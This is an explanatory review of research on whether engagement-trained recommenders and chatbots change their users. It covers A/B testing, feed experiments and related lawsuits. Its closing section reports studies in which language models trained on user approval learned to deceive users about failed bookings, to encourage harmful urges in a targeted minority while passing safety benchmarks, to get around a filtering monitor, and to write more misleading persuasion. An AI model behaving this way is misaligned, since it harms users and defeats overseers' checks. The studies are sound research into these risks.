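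Carroll and colleagues simulated a long-horizon recommender with an objective similar to Kuaishou's, and it learned to shift users' tastes. Kuaishou's recommender could in principle do the same, but higher retention doesn't show that it did.

Other Kuaishou models still had to pass short tests of watch time. Kuaishou tested the retrieval model in *KuaiFormer* (2024) on 10% of users for one week, and it raised watch time by 0.126% to 0.411%, depending on the part of the service. It also improved a metric called "Novel Surprise", which measures how well a model helps people discover new interests. The metric doesn't distinguish between finding an interest users already had and creating a new one.

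### A survey question about coming back

Companies can also ask users directly what they expect to do in the future. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) reported that several platforms had each found at least one survey-based predictor that correlated with long-term retention, but its authors knew of no clear public evidence that using such predictors in ranking helped. Two years later, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta published a test of one such predictor in *Retentive Relevance*. They showed people a video and then asked how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like it, collecting 63,708 answers in 18 countries between December 2024 and January 2025.

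The researchers compared this question with two others, about whether the video was worth the person's time and how well it matched their interests. They gave each type of answer to a model that already had the person's recent activity and other data, and tested how well it predicted whether the person would come back the next day. The model was right 78.0% of the time without any survey answer and 83.0% of the time with the answer about returning. Neither of the other answers made a significant difference.

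People's answers about whether a video was worth their time and whether they would return had a correlation of 0.63. But the "worth your time" answer didn't help predict return once the model had the other data. If this holds more generally, a platform that selects for next-day retention may be selecting for something other than what its users consider worthwhile.

Most people never see the survey, so Bakhshi and colleagues trained another model to predict how they would answer. The ranker raises a video's score if the predicted chance of a positive answer is above 76%, lowers it if the chance is below 38%, and otherwise leaves it alone. They tested the new ranker for 14 days:

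| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Sessions per user | +0.030% (±0.026) |
| Likes | +0.169% (±0.100) |
| Skips | −0.188% (±0.085) |
| Reported content | −1.36% (±0.11) |
| "Not interested" feedback | −2.6% (±1.3) |

The paper labels these changes as percentages in one place and percentage points in another, but sessions per user can't change by a percentage point. The team measures retention by sessions per user. The gain in sessions per user is small and barely statistically significant, while the fall in complaints is larger and much clearer. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that a two-week test can't show whether users benefit in the longer term.

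The new signal also lets a short-sighted ranker favour videos that make viewers want more. Someone who already loves chess might say they will return for more chess videos, but so might someone whose interest began with the video. The ranker would promote the video in both cases, without planning ahead or waiting for anyone to return.

### How Google measured a lasting change in its users

Google's research on search ads measured much more directly how a product changes its users. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) studied whether the ads people see affect how willing they are to click on ads later. They call a decrease in this willingness "ads blindness" and an increase "ads sightedness".

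A long A/B test can't by itself measure how the ads people have seen change their later behavior. If one group sees more ads than another for three months, their click rates on the last day may differ because of the ads they see that day or because of their experiences over the three months. The immediate effect of the ads is often much larger than the effect of past experience, and it varies with the season and with other updates to the search engine. Hohnhold and colleagues found it practically impossible to remove these variations with a statistical model.

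The researchers solved the problem by giving both groups the same treatment before and after the test. They use the first period to check that random assignment has produced comparable groups. During the test, which usually lasts about three months, one group gets a different treatment, such as more ads. If one group still clicks less often in the period afterward, which the researchers call a post-period, the difference should come from what its members saw during the test.

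The post-period gives a result only after the test ends. To follow the change as it happens, Hohnhold and colleagues added a third group, which also gets the new treatment but has different members every day, drawn from a large pool of users who almost always see the ordinary ads. On day 60, for instance, the long-term group and the daily group both see the new ads, but only the long-term group has been seeing them for two months. The difference in how often the two groups click is the effect of those two months of exposure.

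Hohnhold and colleagues applied this method to ten changes in the number and ranking of ads. In each case, people's willingness to click gradually approached a new level. The researchers could describe all ten changes reasonably well with a curve of the form

change after d days = final change × (1 − e^(−βd))

using the same learning rate, β, each time. Whether willingness rose or fell depended on the quality of the ads people had seen or clicked on. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, define quality by how relevant an ad is and how good the page behind it is.

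The learned changes were often much smaller than the immediate effects, but a small change can still reverse a decision. In a hypothetical example, showing more ads raises total clicks by 6% at first but eventually makes people 8% less willing to click, with half of that decline in the first 60 days.

| Time since the change | Effect on total clicks |
|---|---|
| First day | +6.0% |
| 14 days | +4.7% |
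| 90 days | +0.5% |
| Long run | −2.5% |

A company that ran a two-week test would launch the version with more ads and later lose clicks. Even a three-month test would slightly favour that version. A post-period would reveal the decline in users' willingness to click, and the curve would help the company estimate how much further that willingness would fall.

In 2011, Google used what it had learned to change the formula that determines which search ads appear, and in what order, to account for each ad's long-term effect on users. After also finding strong long-term effects on smartphones, it cut the number of ads in mobile search by about half over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that this benefited both users and the business.

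Google also built a model that predicts these long-term effects from measurements in a short test, and included its predictions in the criterion for judging new versions of the ads system. Google could then choose a version partly because engineers expected it to make people more willing to click on ads. This is the clearest case on record of a company choosing versions for how they change users. Google did this deliberately, whereas Krueger and colleagues are concerned with unintended selection.

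In Google's case, this kind of selection favoured better ads because quality made people more willing to click. That might not be true of changes to the user interface, whose effects Hohnhold and colleagues found much harder to predict. For example, an interface that made ads look more like ordinary search results might get people into the habit of clicking on them without improving the ads.

Willingness to click on ads isn't quite a preference either. After seeing several useless ads, people may learn that Google's ads are rarely worth a click but still want the same things as before. Post-period measurements can't distinguish this learning from a change in habit or taste.

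The experiments also tracked browser cookies instead of people and measured average changes across groups. If a treatment affected which cookies lasted, the groups could differ without any individual having changed. Hohnhold and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain their results, because it's hard to see why ad quality would reliably predict such an error. They also found that the effects varied in size sensibly with the strength of the treatment.

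Effects of this kind can take more than a few months to develop. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (2024) describes an experiment in which Pandora, a music service, varied the number of audio ads for almost 35 million listeners over 21 months. Sigerson and colleagues report that the effects after a year could be more than double those after two months.

### When a longer test picks a different winner

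Sigerson and colleagues collected several cases in which a recommender or notification system looked better or worse depending on when the company measured it:

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality rules from its ranking | Higher activity after one month, with about 0.4% more posts viewed | Lower activity after two years |
| Facebook sent only the more relevant notifications | Less time spent at first | More time spent after a year |
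| YouTube ranked "trashy" or tabloid-style videos lower | 0.5% less watch time after three weeks | More watch time than the comparison group after three months |

In the first case, removing the rules against clickbait and pages that exist mainly to carry ads mattered most. In all three cases, as with Google's ads, low-quality content raised activity at first but made people less inclined to come back. A company that chose recommenders by their early results would therefore have kept versions that eventually drove people away. Selecting on results over a longer period would have corrected this, but it would also have given more credit to a version that slowly built a habit of returning.

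Such reversals seem to be rare. The workshop participants thought the published literature exaggerates how common they are because they are interesting. In an analysis of 200 tests at Netflix, the launch decision after two weeks matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. Microsoft researchers could not find any experiment in which a significant result later became significant in the opposite direction. These findings suggest that short tests usually indicate the right direction of an effect, although two months may be too short to reveal slow changes in taste.

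The size of an effect is harder to extrapolate, particularly for retention. Participants reported that on social media, a ranking change's effect on daily users takes about a month to reach half its eventual size. If the effect follows the same type of curve as in Google's ads, a two-week test ends when it has reached only about 28% of its eventual size. The test may still favour the right version, but it greatly understates a version's effect on retention relative to effects that appear immediately.

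Some companies also measure the combined effect of many changes. Collis, in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, writes that Facebook excludes a group of users from its interventions to measure the interventions' longer-term cumulative effect. Comparing other users with this group can show how much a series of changes has affected people's behaviour, but not which versions were responsible or why each one won its test.

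### What plaintiffs allege and what juries have found

Lawsuits over addictive design have produced further evidence of what companies knew. A court filing by plaintiffs suing Meta and other platforms, reported by Reuters in November 2025, described an internal Meta study from 2020 called Project Mercury. According to the filing, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, and Meta then ended the research. Meta says it stopped because the study's method was flawed. The filing is the plaintiffs' account, not a court's finding. The study also concerned the effect of using Facebook at all and did not compare versions of its ranking system.

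In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a child (Common Dreams, *'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, 2026). The jury also found that Meta had designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026). A judge refused to overturn the verdict in June (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and Meta appealed in July.

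Similar but unproven allegations have reached trial in other cases. CNA's *Meta meets its own 'tobacco' moment in court* (2026) covers a trial that began in August over claims that Meta designed its platforms to be addictive to children. CBS News' *Jury selection begins in Meta and Snap trial* covers another case, in which the plaintiffs allege that features such as endless scrolling kept them hooked and harmed their mental health.

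In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design breached the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It cited endless scrolling, autoplay, push notifications and TikTok's highly personalized recommender. TikTok can contest the Commission's case before any final decision.

A jury or regulator can find a design addictive without knowing how the company chose it. Executives might have asked for endless scrolling because they expected it to keep people on the app, or engineers might have tried ten layouts and kept the one with the highest retention. Both could harm a user equally, but only the second involves an outer selection loop.

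A company could test whether such a loop favours versions that change users by adding Google's post-period to its ordinary A/B tests. Over hundreds of tests, engineers could check whether the company tended to launch the versions that changed people's behaviour more. That would estimate the covariance in Price's equation, but the engineers would still have to work out whether each winner would have won without its effect on users.

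## Field experiments on what feeds do to users

In 2021, sceptics of Russell's claim about predictable users argued that making people more predictable is hard. With existing algorithms, they said, any gain from doing it would be lost in the noise and far smaller than the gain from showing people what they already like to click on. They accepted that a recommender can make someone's next clicks easier to predict by introducing them to a new YouTube channel. But learning about a channel may not change what that person wants.

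A test on millions of people averages out most of the noise, so noise is a smaller obstacle for an outer selection loop than for a model learning from one person's clicks. But a larger test doesn't remove differences in how well the versions serve users' present tastes. If version A gets 0.5% more watch time by ranking videos better, and version B gets 0.1% more by changing its users, A wins however many people are in the test. B's effect on its users can decide the result only if the two versions serve present tastes about equally well. That may be common on a mature platform such as Kuaishou, where new versions win by small margins.

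A participant in the same discussion proposed a way to test whether training selects a model because it changes users. The test is whether training would still have picked a model that shows just as much extreme political content if that content did not make people's views more predictable. The participant guessed that it would, because extreme content also gets immediate clicks. In that case, the content might still change people, but training would not have selected the model for that reason.

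Field experiments have mostly tested whether feeds change people at all. Many measure political attitudes, which mix beliefs and loyalties with preferences.

### Political attitudes

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed in place of the ranked one. These users saw substantially different political content and used the platforms less, but the researchers detected no effect on polarization or political attitudes. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) lists three more experiments on Meta's platforms from that election, none of which shifted political attitudes. One limited reshared posts, one moved posts from like-minded sources down the feed, and one removed political advertising.

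These results are strong evidence against the idea that Facebook's ranking was keeping users polarized and that removing it would soon make them less polarized. The researchers changed real feeds during a heated campaign, and several different changes had no detectable effect on attitudes. But the participants were already used to the platforms' normal feeds. If ranking had changed their views years earlier, removing it for one election wouldn't necessarily change them back.

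Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, could test this possibility because X let its users choose between a ranked and a chronological feed in 2023. About a quarter of the participants were using the chronological feed when the study began. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one feed or the other and paid them to stay on it for an average of seven weeks. Some people therefore switched the ranked feed on, while others switched it off. Among the 4,965 who finished, the effects in standard deviations were:

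| Outcome | Switching the ranked feed on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Conservative views on policy and current news | +0.12 | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 (not significant) | 0.00 (not significant) |
| Following conservative activists | +0.18 | −0.01 (not significant) |

Affective polarization is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other one. An effect of 0.12 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of a group to about the 55th percentile. People who switched on the ranked feed were, for example, 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. The change seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed.

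X's ranked feed also showed more conservative posts than the chronological one, and 58% fewer posts from news organizations, so opinions moved towards what the feed showed more of. The trial supports the general claim that a commercial feed can change opinions, but not Russell's more specific claim that feeds make people easier to predict, which the researchers didn't measure.

The difference between switching the feed on and switching it off may also arise because the people who switched it on had previously chosen to avoid it. They may differ from other users in personality or in how they respond to new content. The difference remained after Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the two groups to match on characteristics such as age and education, but they couldn't rule out unmeasured traits. The trial also covers only one platform in one summer, and the direction of the effect may depend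 on the owner's politics. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that party identity may take much longer to shift than opinions about current issues, which would explain why several weeks of exposure changed opinions but not party identity.

A chronological feed changes many things at once, so the effects of different kinds of content might cancel out. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024, published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues therefore changed the position of only one kind of post. A browser extension sent each participant's X feed to a language model, which flagged posts that showed at least four of eight signs of hostility to the other party or to democratic rules, such as support for political violence.

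The study ran for ten days, and the feeds changed only in the last seven. In one experiment, with 727 people, the extension pushed flagged posts down the feed of the treated group, which then saw 91% fewer of them than the control group. The treated group ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100 (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 4.1). In a parallel experiment with 529 people, the extension added flagged posts, and feelings towards the other party cooled by 2.5 degrees (0.2 to 4.8). The intervals nearly reach zero, but the two experiments reassuringly gave effects of similar size in opposite directions. Participants who saw fewer flagged posts also reported less anger while scrolling. That difference had disappeared by the final survey, so the feed probably affected moods only briefly.

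Stray and colleagues tested whether such effects last. They followed 9,386 users of Facebook, X and Reddit for up to six months around the 2024 election. A browser extension applied one of five new rankings to most participants' feeds and left a control group's feeds unchanged. For example, some rankings promoted posts that showed curiosity or compassion, and another added news from a range of reliable outlets.

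On average, the new rankings reduced affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations, including a fall of 1.5 degrees in the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties. Two rankings had significant effects individually, one that added news (0.044) and one that promoted constructive posts and pushed down toxic ones (0.042). The study had ten main outcomes, so even if the rankings had no effect, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one outcome passed the 5% significance threshold, assuming the outcomes were independent. However, all five rankings moved polarization in the same direction, and the effect was similar in size to Piccardi's. The rankings had no detectable effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy with the other party or support for political violence.

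Experiments on video recommendations have found smaller effects. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with nearly 9,000 people on a website that resembled YouTube. An earlier version of the paper, *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (Liu, Baum and colleagues, 2023), explains the method. Participants started with a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose each next video from four recommendations, up to five videos in total. Some got recommendations that mostly took the same side as the video they had just watched, while others got an even mix of both sides. All the videos came from YouTube, and the researchers built both sets of recommendations by editing YouTube's own.

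The slanted recommendations changed which videos people picked and how long they stayed, but had little or no effect on their opinions. This is good evidence against a popular account in which YouTube quickly radicalizes ordinary viewers by recommending increasingly partisan videos. It is weaker evidence about slow change, because people watched for an average of 23 minutes, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*. Liu and colleagues note that their design doesn't cover long exposure or unusually susceptible people.

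Other YouTube research supports the sceptics' point about present tastes. *YouTube's algorithm isn't radicalizing people, study finds*, an article in The Brighter Side of News, describes a study that compared real users with bots that followed YouTube's recommendations. On average, the bots watched less partisan content than the corresponding users, so people were apparently choosing more partisan videos than the recommender alone would have led them to. The comparison doesn't show where their taste for those videos came from, though, and earlier recommendations may have contributed to it.

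The studies that found no effect can rule out large effects much better than small ones. With n people in each of two groups, the smallest effect that a simple comparison has an 80% chance of detecting is about

2.8 × √(2/n) standard deviations

The smallest effect an experiment can reliably detect is about 0.08 standard deviations with 2,500 people per group and 0.00125 with 10 million, about 60 times smaller. A large platform can therefore select on effects too small for academic studies to detect. But it would be selecting on engagement, so a small change in attitudes would affect the selection only if it also changed how much people used the product.

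### Time spent

Ranked feeds seem to increase use. Meta's users engaged less with a chronological feed, and people on X engaged more after switching the ranked feed on. But ranking could increase use without changing people. In Gauthier's data, the average post had 13,212 likes in the ranked feed and 2,781 in the chronological one, and posts as popular as those in the ranked feed might hold people's attention from the first day.

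Accounts of the Piccardi experiment differ on whether removing hostile posts reduced use. The 2024 manuscript reports no significant effect on the number of sessions, time on X or the rate of likes and reposts, but notes that a larger study might find small differences. The Decoder, covering the published version, reports that people with less hostile feeds spent less time on the platform and gave fewer likes. ScienceBlog adds that they saw fewer posts but engaged slightly more often with those they saw.

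If the published result is right, hostile posts make people feel colder towards the other party and keep them on X a little longer. A company that chose rankings by time spent would tend to keep the ones that made its users more hostile, so the covariance in Price's equation would be positive. But the extra time could come entirely from hostile posts holding people's attention while the posts are on the screen. Piccardi and colleagues did not test whether becoming more hostile makes people come back more, an effect Russell's argument would need.

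The covariance may also have a different sign on different platforms. The new rankings in Stray's experiment, which reduced polarization, had these average effects on active time:

| Platform | Change in minutes per day |
|---|---|
| Facebook | −0.37 |
| Reddit | −0.20 |
| X | +0.32 |

Selecting by time spent would have disfavoured most of these rankings on Facebook and Reddit, but favoured four of the five on X. The fifth promoted political posts that a language model rated as likely to appeal to both Republicans and Democrats, and people who got it spent less time on X. Stray and colleagues conclude that platforms haven't necessarily found the best available trade-off between engagement and social benefit. All the figures are for desktop use because the extension couldn't change feeds in mobile apps.

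A ranking that reduces polarization may also be less pleasant to use. On average, participants with the new rankings rated their experience slightly worse, by 0.038 standard deviations. The decline came mainly from two rankings, one that added news and one that showed political posts contradicting stereotypes about each party. The researchers suspect that people disliked seeing bad news and uncomfortable opinions, or that the added posts displaced ones they valued.

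### What users say they want

A feed can get people to use it more without showing them more of what they say they want. Milli and colleagues collected each person's ranked and chronological Twitter feeds at the same moment. According to *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), which reuses their data, the ranked feed contained more emotional posts and more attacks on opposing groups, though people didn't necessarily say they preferred such posts. Stray and colleagues add that political tweets the algorithm recommended left users feeling angry or sad.

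The comparison measures what people thought of two feeds at one moment, so it can't show that either feed changed their preferences. Someone may want to read something calm, click on an insult, and still want something calm afterwards. A recommender trained on clicks would learn from that click whether or not the person's preferences had changed.

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) studied this kind of conflict directly in *Digital Addiction*, a randomized experiment with smartphone users. They let some participants set limits on their own future screen time. These participants cut their use substantially, which suggests that they had been using their phones more than they wanted to, since people who consistently wanted to use their phones as much as they did would have had no reason to set binding limits. *Digital Addiction* estimates that self-control problems account for 31% of social media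 use.

They also paid some participants to use social media less for a limited time. These participants continued to use it less after the payments ended, which is consistent with the idea that using social media today makes people want or expect to use it tomorrow. Participants seemed to give this effect little thought when deciding how much to use social media.

Version B in the earlier example gains from this kind of habit. The experiment makes that part of the theory more credible, because it shows that a few weeks of different behaviour can affect later use. But it varied how much people used social media, not which version of a feed they saw, so it doesn't show that some versions form stronger habits than others.

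### What people choose afterwards

In the trial on X, people who switched the ranked feed on were more likely to follow conservative activists by the end. Those follows remain if the user turns the ranked feed off, and they add the accounts' posts to the chronological feed. Gauthier and colleagues compared the chronological feeds of people who had switched with those of people who had never switched. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher in the switchers' feeds, a relative increase of 60%.

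This could explain why switching off the ranked feed had so little effect. People who had followed activists while using it kept seeing those activists' posts after it was switched off. The same mechanism might explain the null results at Meta, although nobody has shown that it operated there.

Following a new account is weaker evidence of a new taste, because X may only have introduced people to activists they were already inclined to like. Researchers could test this by showing the control group the same accounts once, without the seven weeks of posts, and comparing how many people in each group follow them.

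An experiment on one of China's largest short-video platforms shows how discovery can produce a lasting change in engagement. In spring 2022, the platform ran a campaign of short videos in which 28 celebrities told viewers that it was late and time to sleep. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* reports the results for 200,000 users, half of them from a randomly chosen treatment group. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the recommender slightly boosted the reminders in this group's rankings. The boost ended for each user once one reminder had appeared in their feed.

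About 18% of the treatment group received a reminder during the week, against 2% of the control group. The treatment group's late-night use then rose by 14.75% and its total use by 2.18%, although the campaign was meant to encourage people to go to bed. Total use stayed about 1% above the control group's for six weeks after the campaign, and late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week.

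The researchers think the campaign revealed an interest in celebrities that some people already had and the recommender had underestimated. The recommender had rarely shown these people celebrity videos, so it had few responses from which to correct the estimate. The campaign made it show them one, and it used their responses to adjust what it showed them later.

Several results fit this explanation. Before the campaign, some kinds of video had often appeared alongside celebrity videos in people's feeds, and these tended to gain the largest share of recommendations afterwards. Viewing of live broadcasts, which the campaign's change to the ranking didn't affect, stayed the same. If the reminders had simply made people fonder of the app, they would probably have watched more broadcasts too.

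Other results fit less well. In the eight weeks after the campaign, celebrity entertainment's share of recommendations rose only 0.6%, while the share for games rose 3.9%. People may watch different things late at night, so staying up later could have changed the mix of videos by itself. The researchers expected the largest effect among people who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates have that pattern, but the differences between groups aren't statistically significant. The total effect is also surprisingly large for a campaign that changed at most about one in 400 of a person's daily videos.

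Whatever the cause, ordinary learning from clicks was enough for the effect to persist, without anyone at the platform having to select a version. If the platform had judged the campaign by engagement in an A/B test, it would have counted as a success and might have become permanent, even though it did the opposite of what its designers intended.

The experiment also points to a problem with using Google's post-period comparison on a personalized feed. Giving both groups the same software after a test doesn't give them the same treatment, because their profiles now differ. To find out whether its users had changed, a company would also have to restore their pre-test profiles or show both groups the same fixed set of videos.

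### Twenty years of book ratings

Experiments lasting weeks or months can't follow preferences over decades. In *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?*, Rystrøm (2023) used Amazon customers' book ratings from 1998 to 2018 to test whether it had become harder for people to change their preferences, as one would expect if Amazon profited from making its customers more predictable.

Rystrøm used a measure called Barrier-to-Exit. It estimates how strongly a customer prefers a category, such as thrillers, by adding up the customer's ratings in a given period, weighted by how well each book fits the category. A customer's preference counts as changed when this total falls from more than two standard deviations above its recent average to more than two below. The barrier is the sum of the totals in between, so it is higher for someone who keeps rating thrillers for a long time before the change registers.

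Among just over 50,000 customers, the barrier grew by about 1.8% a year, or 43% over the two decades, after Rystrøm controlled for how many books they had rated in the period. The trend is statistically very clear, but its cause is unclear because there was no comparison group of readers who bought books without Amazon's recommendations. Amazon's customers and the books on sale also changed greatly over those years, and there are few observations from the early years. Ratings are an indirect measure, because the recommender probably learns more from what people browse and buy.

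The sample is also far from typical. The full data set covers about 15 million people, but the measure can be calculated only for very active reviewers whose ratings swung from one extreme to the other. It leaves out anyone whose preferences never changed, including any customers for whom Amazon's recommendations made change impossible. Rystrøm therefore does not regard the trend as a "smoking gun" for manipulation.

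*Understanding or Manipulation* (2024) uses a benchmark instead of a field study to study the related question of whether a recommender that gets more clicks understands its users better or is better at tempting them. The benchmark estimates users' initial preferences, trains recommenders, and lets them interact with the users. It then measures how far preferences have shifted and how far the recommender has manipulated people's choices.

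Some recommenders with high click-through rates were no better at identifying users' initial preferences. They got more clicks by prompting users to choose items they hadn't favoured at first. The training data made a notable difference, especially to the more powerful algorithms. These results directly show that engagement doesn't reveal whether a recommender has identified users' preferences or manipulated them, but only in tests on synthetic and existing data sets. They don't show how much of a real platform's improvement comes from each.

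### Slow effects, shared effects and reasons for selection

Stray and colleagues think six months was long enough to capture the full effect of their rankings, because users generally finish adjusting to a change in about three months. That may be true of how people use a site, but it is less certain for party loyalty or musical taste, which can take years to form.

Short experiments can miss such slow effects. This matters more when asking whether feeds change people than when asking whether companies select feeds that do, because the ordinary launch tests companies use to choose feeds usually miss slow effects too. The short experiments lasted about as long as those tests and found small effects on some attitudes and none on others.

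They also changed the feeds of only a small share of users. If a platform changed every feed, users' friends would share different posts, and creators would have different incentives. Stray and colleagues expect a platform-wide change to strengthen the effect of their rankings, since less polarized people share less polarizing posts. The effect could be weaker if creators learned to make hostile posts that a classifier doesn't recognize.

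So far, researchers can only model such changes. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulates switching everybody to chronological feeds. Engagement fell by an average of 1.5 retweets per user, and attention spread more evenly across the accounts that people already retweeted. But engagement rose in a third of the runs, so even the direction of the effect is uncertain for any one platform.

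None of these experiments shows why a company chose its feed. Gauthier and colleagues tested the feed X was already using, and Piccardi and Stray tested rankings that academics had designed. The results could be the same whether X kept its ranking because it changed people's opinions, despite that effect, or without anyone noticing it.

A platform could run a version of the test from the 2021 discussion by using another part of Google's method, a group with new members every day. Engineers would compare versions A and B among people who had used each for only a day, too little time for either to change them much, and then among people who had used each for several weeks. If B won both times, the company would probably have chosen it whether or not it changed anyone. If B won only among the long-term users, its accumulated effect on them, or on the recommender's data about them, must have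 made the difference. A feed with more extreme content might well win both comparisons, since it could attract more clicks from the first day.

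## Controlled experiments with language models and their users

Academics can't retrain Facebook's ranking system on its users' clicks, but they can download a language model, train it on approval and read what it writes. Such experiments can show which traits this training reinforces, including whether the model learns to manipulate people. Other researchers randomly assign people to chatbots that differ in flattery or warmth and measure how the people change. These trials can show whether the traits reinforced by approval affect users.

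### Training on thumbs up and thumbs down

Chatbot companies get free feedback when users click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied what a model learns from such ratings. They simulated the users, partly because the experiment could have harmed real ones.

The experiments used four settings. In one, users tell a therapy-style chatbot about a harmful urge. In another, the chatbot tries to book a ticket and the booking tool fails, which the user can't see. In the third, users ask whether to try something harmful that they haven't done before. In the fourth, they ask political questions that reveal their own opinions. Another language model played the users and rated the chatbot's replies.

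The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that already had safety training. In each round it talked with simulated users, and a program selected the conversations with especially high or low ratings. KTO, a training method that needs only single replies labelled good or bad, then made replies like the highly rated ones more likely and replies like the low-rated ones less likely. The new model held the next round's conversations. Each model therefore started with the previous model's weights and learned from simulated users' reactions to that model. Kuaishou's recommenders are trained the same way, but on the reactions of real users.

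Before this training, the model behaved well in almost every setting. Within a few rounds, it was encouraging users' harmful urges and telling them that failed bookings had gone through. It also omitted the risks when users asked about trying something harmful, and agreed with even extreme political opinions. Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, developed similar behaviour. Conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, so none of this required long-term planning.

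Real users are unlikely to all reward harmful replies, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population. Most users gave good ratings to sound advice, and a minority gave them to encouragement of their harmful urges. Even when the minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to identify them from their background information and encouraged their urges, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The result held when the background information didn't describe these users as gullible.

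A company could easily miss behaviour this selective. If a model targets 2% of users, someone who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none with a susceptible user. Williams and colleagues also ran standard tests for toxic language and for sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. The model that targeted 2% of users scored the same as the original. When the researchers let models write private notes before replying, the notes almost always presented the harmful reply as good for the user.

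They tried two remedies. The first was to mix standard safety examples into every round of training. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour even when safety examples made up 75% of the data, but it improved the model's scores on the standard tests, so the model looked safer than it was.

The second remedy was to have a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. This often helped, but no variant tested was clearly the best. In the therapy and political settings, the filter caught most bad conversations, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from borderline ones that got through. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings. The chatbot instead learned to talk users out of the trip, for instance by raising doubts about the weather, which is harder for a filter to recognize as deceptive.

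These results show that training for user approval can teach a model to manipulate, but mostly without changing what people want. In three of the settings, the model exploited an urge or opinion the user already had, or a failure the user couldn't see. Only the setting about trying something harmful for the first time resembles user tampering, because the chatbot's advice changed what users did and the outcome raised their later ratings. Williams and colleagues call that setting unrealistic, since users who followed the harmful advice had a good experience. They also tried training over as many as ten steps, which would have given a model that plans ahead more to gain, but training was too unstable for harmful behaviour to increase significantly beyond what one or two steps had produced.

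### Competing for buyers, voters and readers

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to win over an audience. A model wrote two sales pitches for the same product, two campaign statements for the same candidate or two social media posts about the same news story. Twenty simulated people, each with a different biography, commented on both texts and picked one. The simpler method, rejection fine-tuning, trained the model to produce more text like the winner. A second method also trained it to predict the audience's comments. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful.

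The researchers then had each trained model compete against its original on new products, candidates and stories, and used GPT-4o to flag harmful content. The table gives results for the method that used comments. A win rate of 50% would mean no improvement.

| Task and type of harm | Model | Win rate against the original | Flagged before training | Flagged after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, misrepresentation | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
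| Sales, misrepresentation | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, disinformation | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, disinformation | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, disinformation | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, disinformation | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Harm rose in five of these six rows, and in nine of the ten comparisons for this method if we also include populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour. The exception is Llama's social media posts, which became more popular and more accurate.

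El and Zou emphasize relative increases, which can make small changes look large. Qwen's misrepresentation in sales rose by 40%, but that was an increase from about 9 flagged pitches to 13 across 1,024 products. The increase in Qwen's social media disinformation, from about 17 posts to 49, is more convincing. Some of the abstract's comparisons also combine different experiments. Its 6.3% gain in sales and 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing come from different training methods, and its election figures come from different models.

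Real people also preferred sales pitches from the trained version of Llama, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). Training made only about one more pitch in 300 misleading enough for GPT-4o to flag, so most of the advantage must have come from something else, such as livelier writing or exaggeration too mild to flag. The harmful trait may have spread alongside a useful one, as with a version B that also ranks videos better.

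The audience in this experiment never changes, because each simulated person reads two messages, picks one and doesn't remember it in the next contest. The results are therefore evidence about which traits competition favours, but not about whether those traits would change an audience that read such messages every day.

### Do real ratings reward agreement?

Both training experiments relied on simulated approval, whereas *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined choices that real people had made between chatbot replies. Developers train models on such choices, often through a reward model. The researchers had a language model grade how much each reply agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. Its judgments of whether agreement was inappropriate matched those of human experts about 92% of the time.

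| Data set | Preferred reply agreed more | Preferred reply agreed less | Difference | Difference for mistaken moral or personal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
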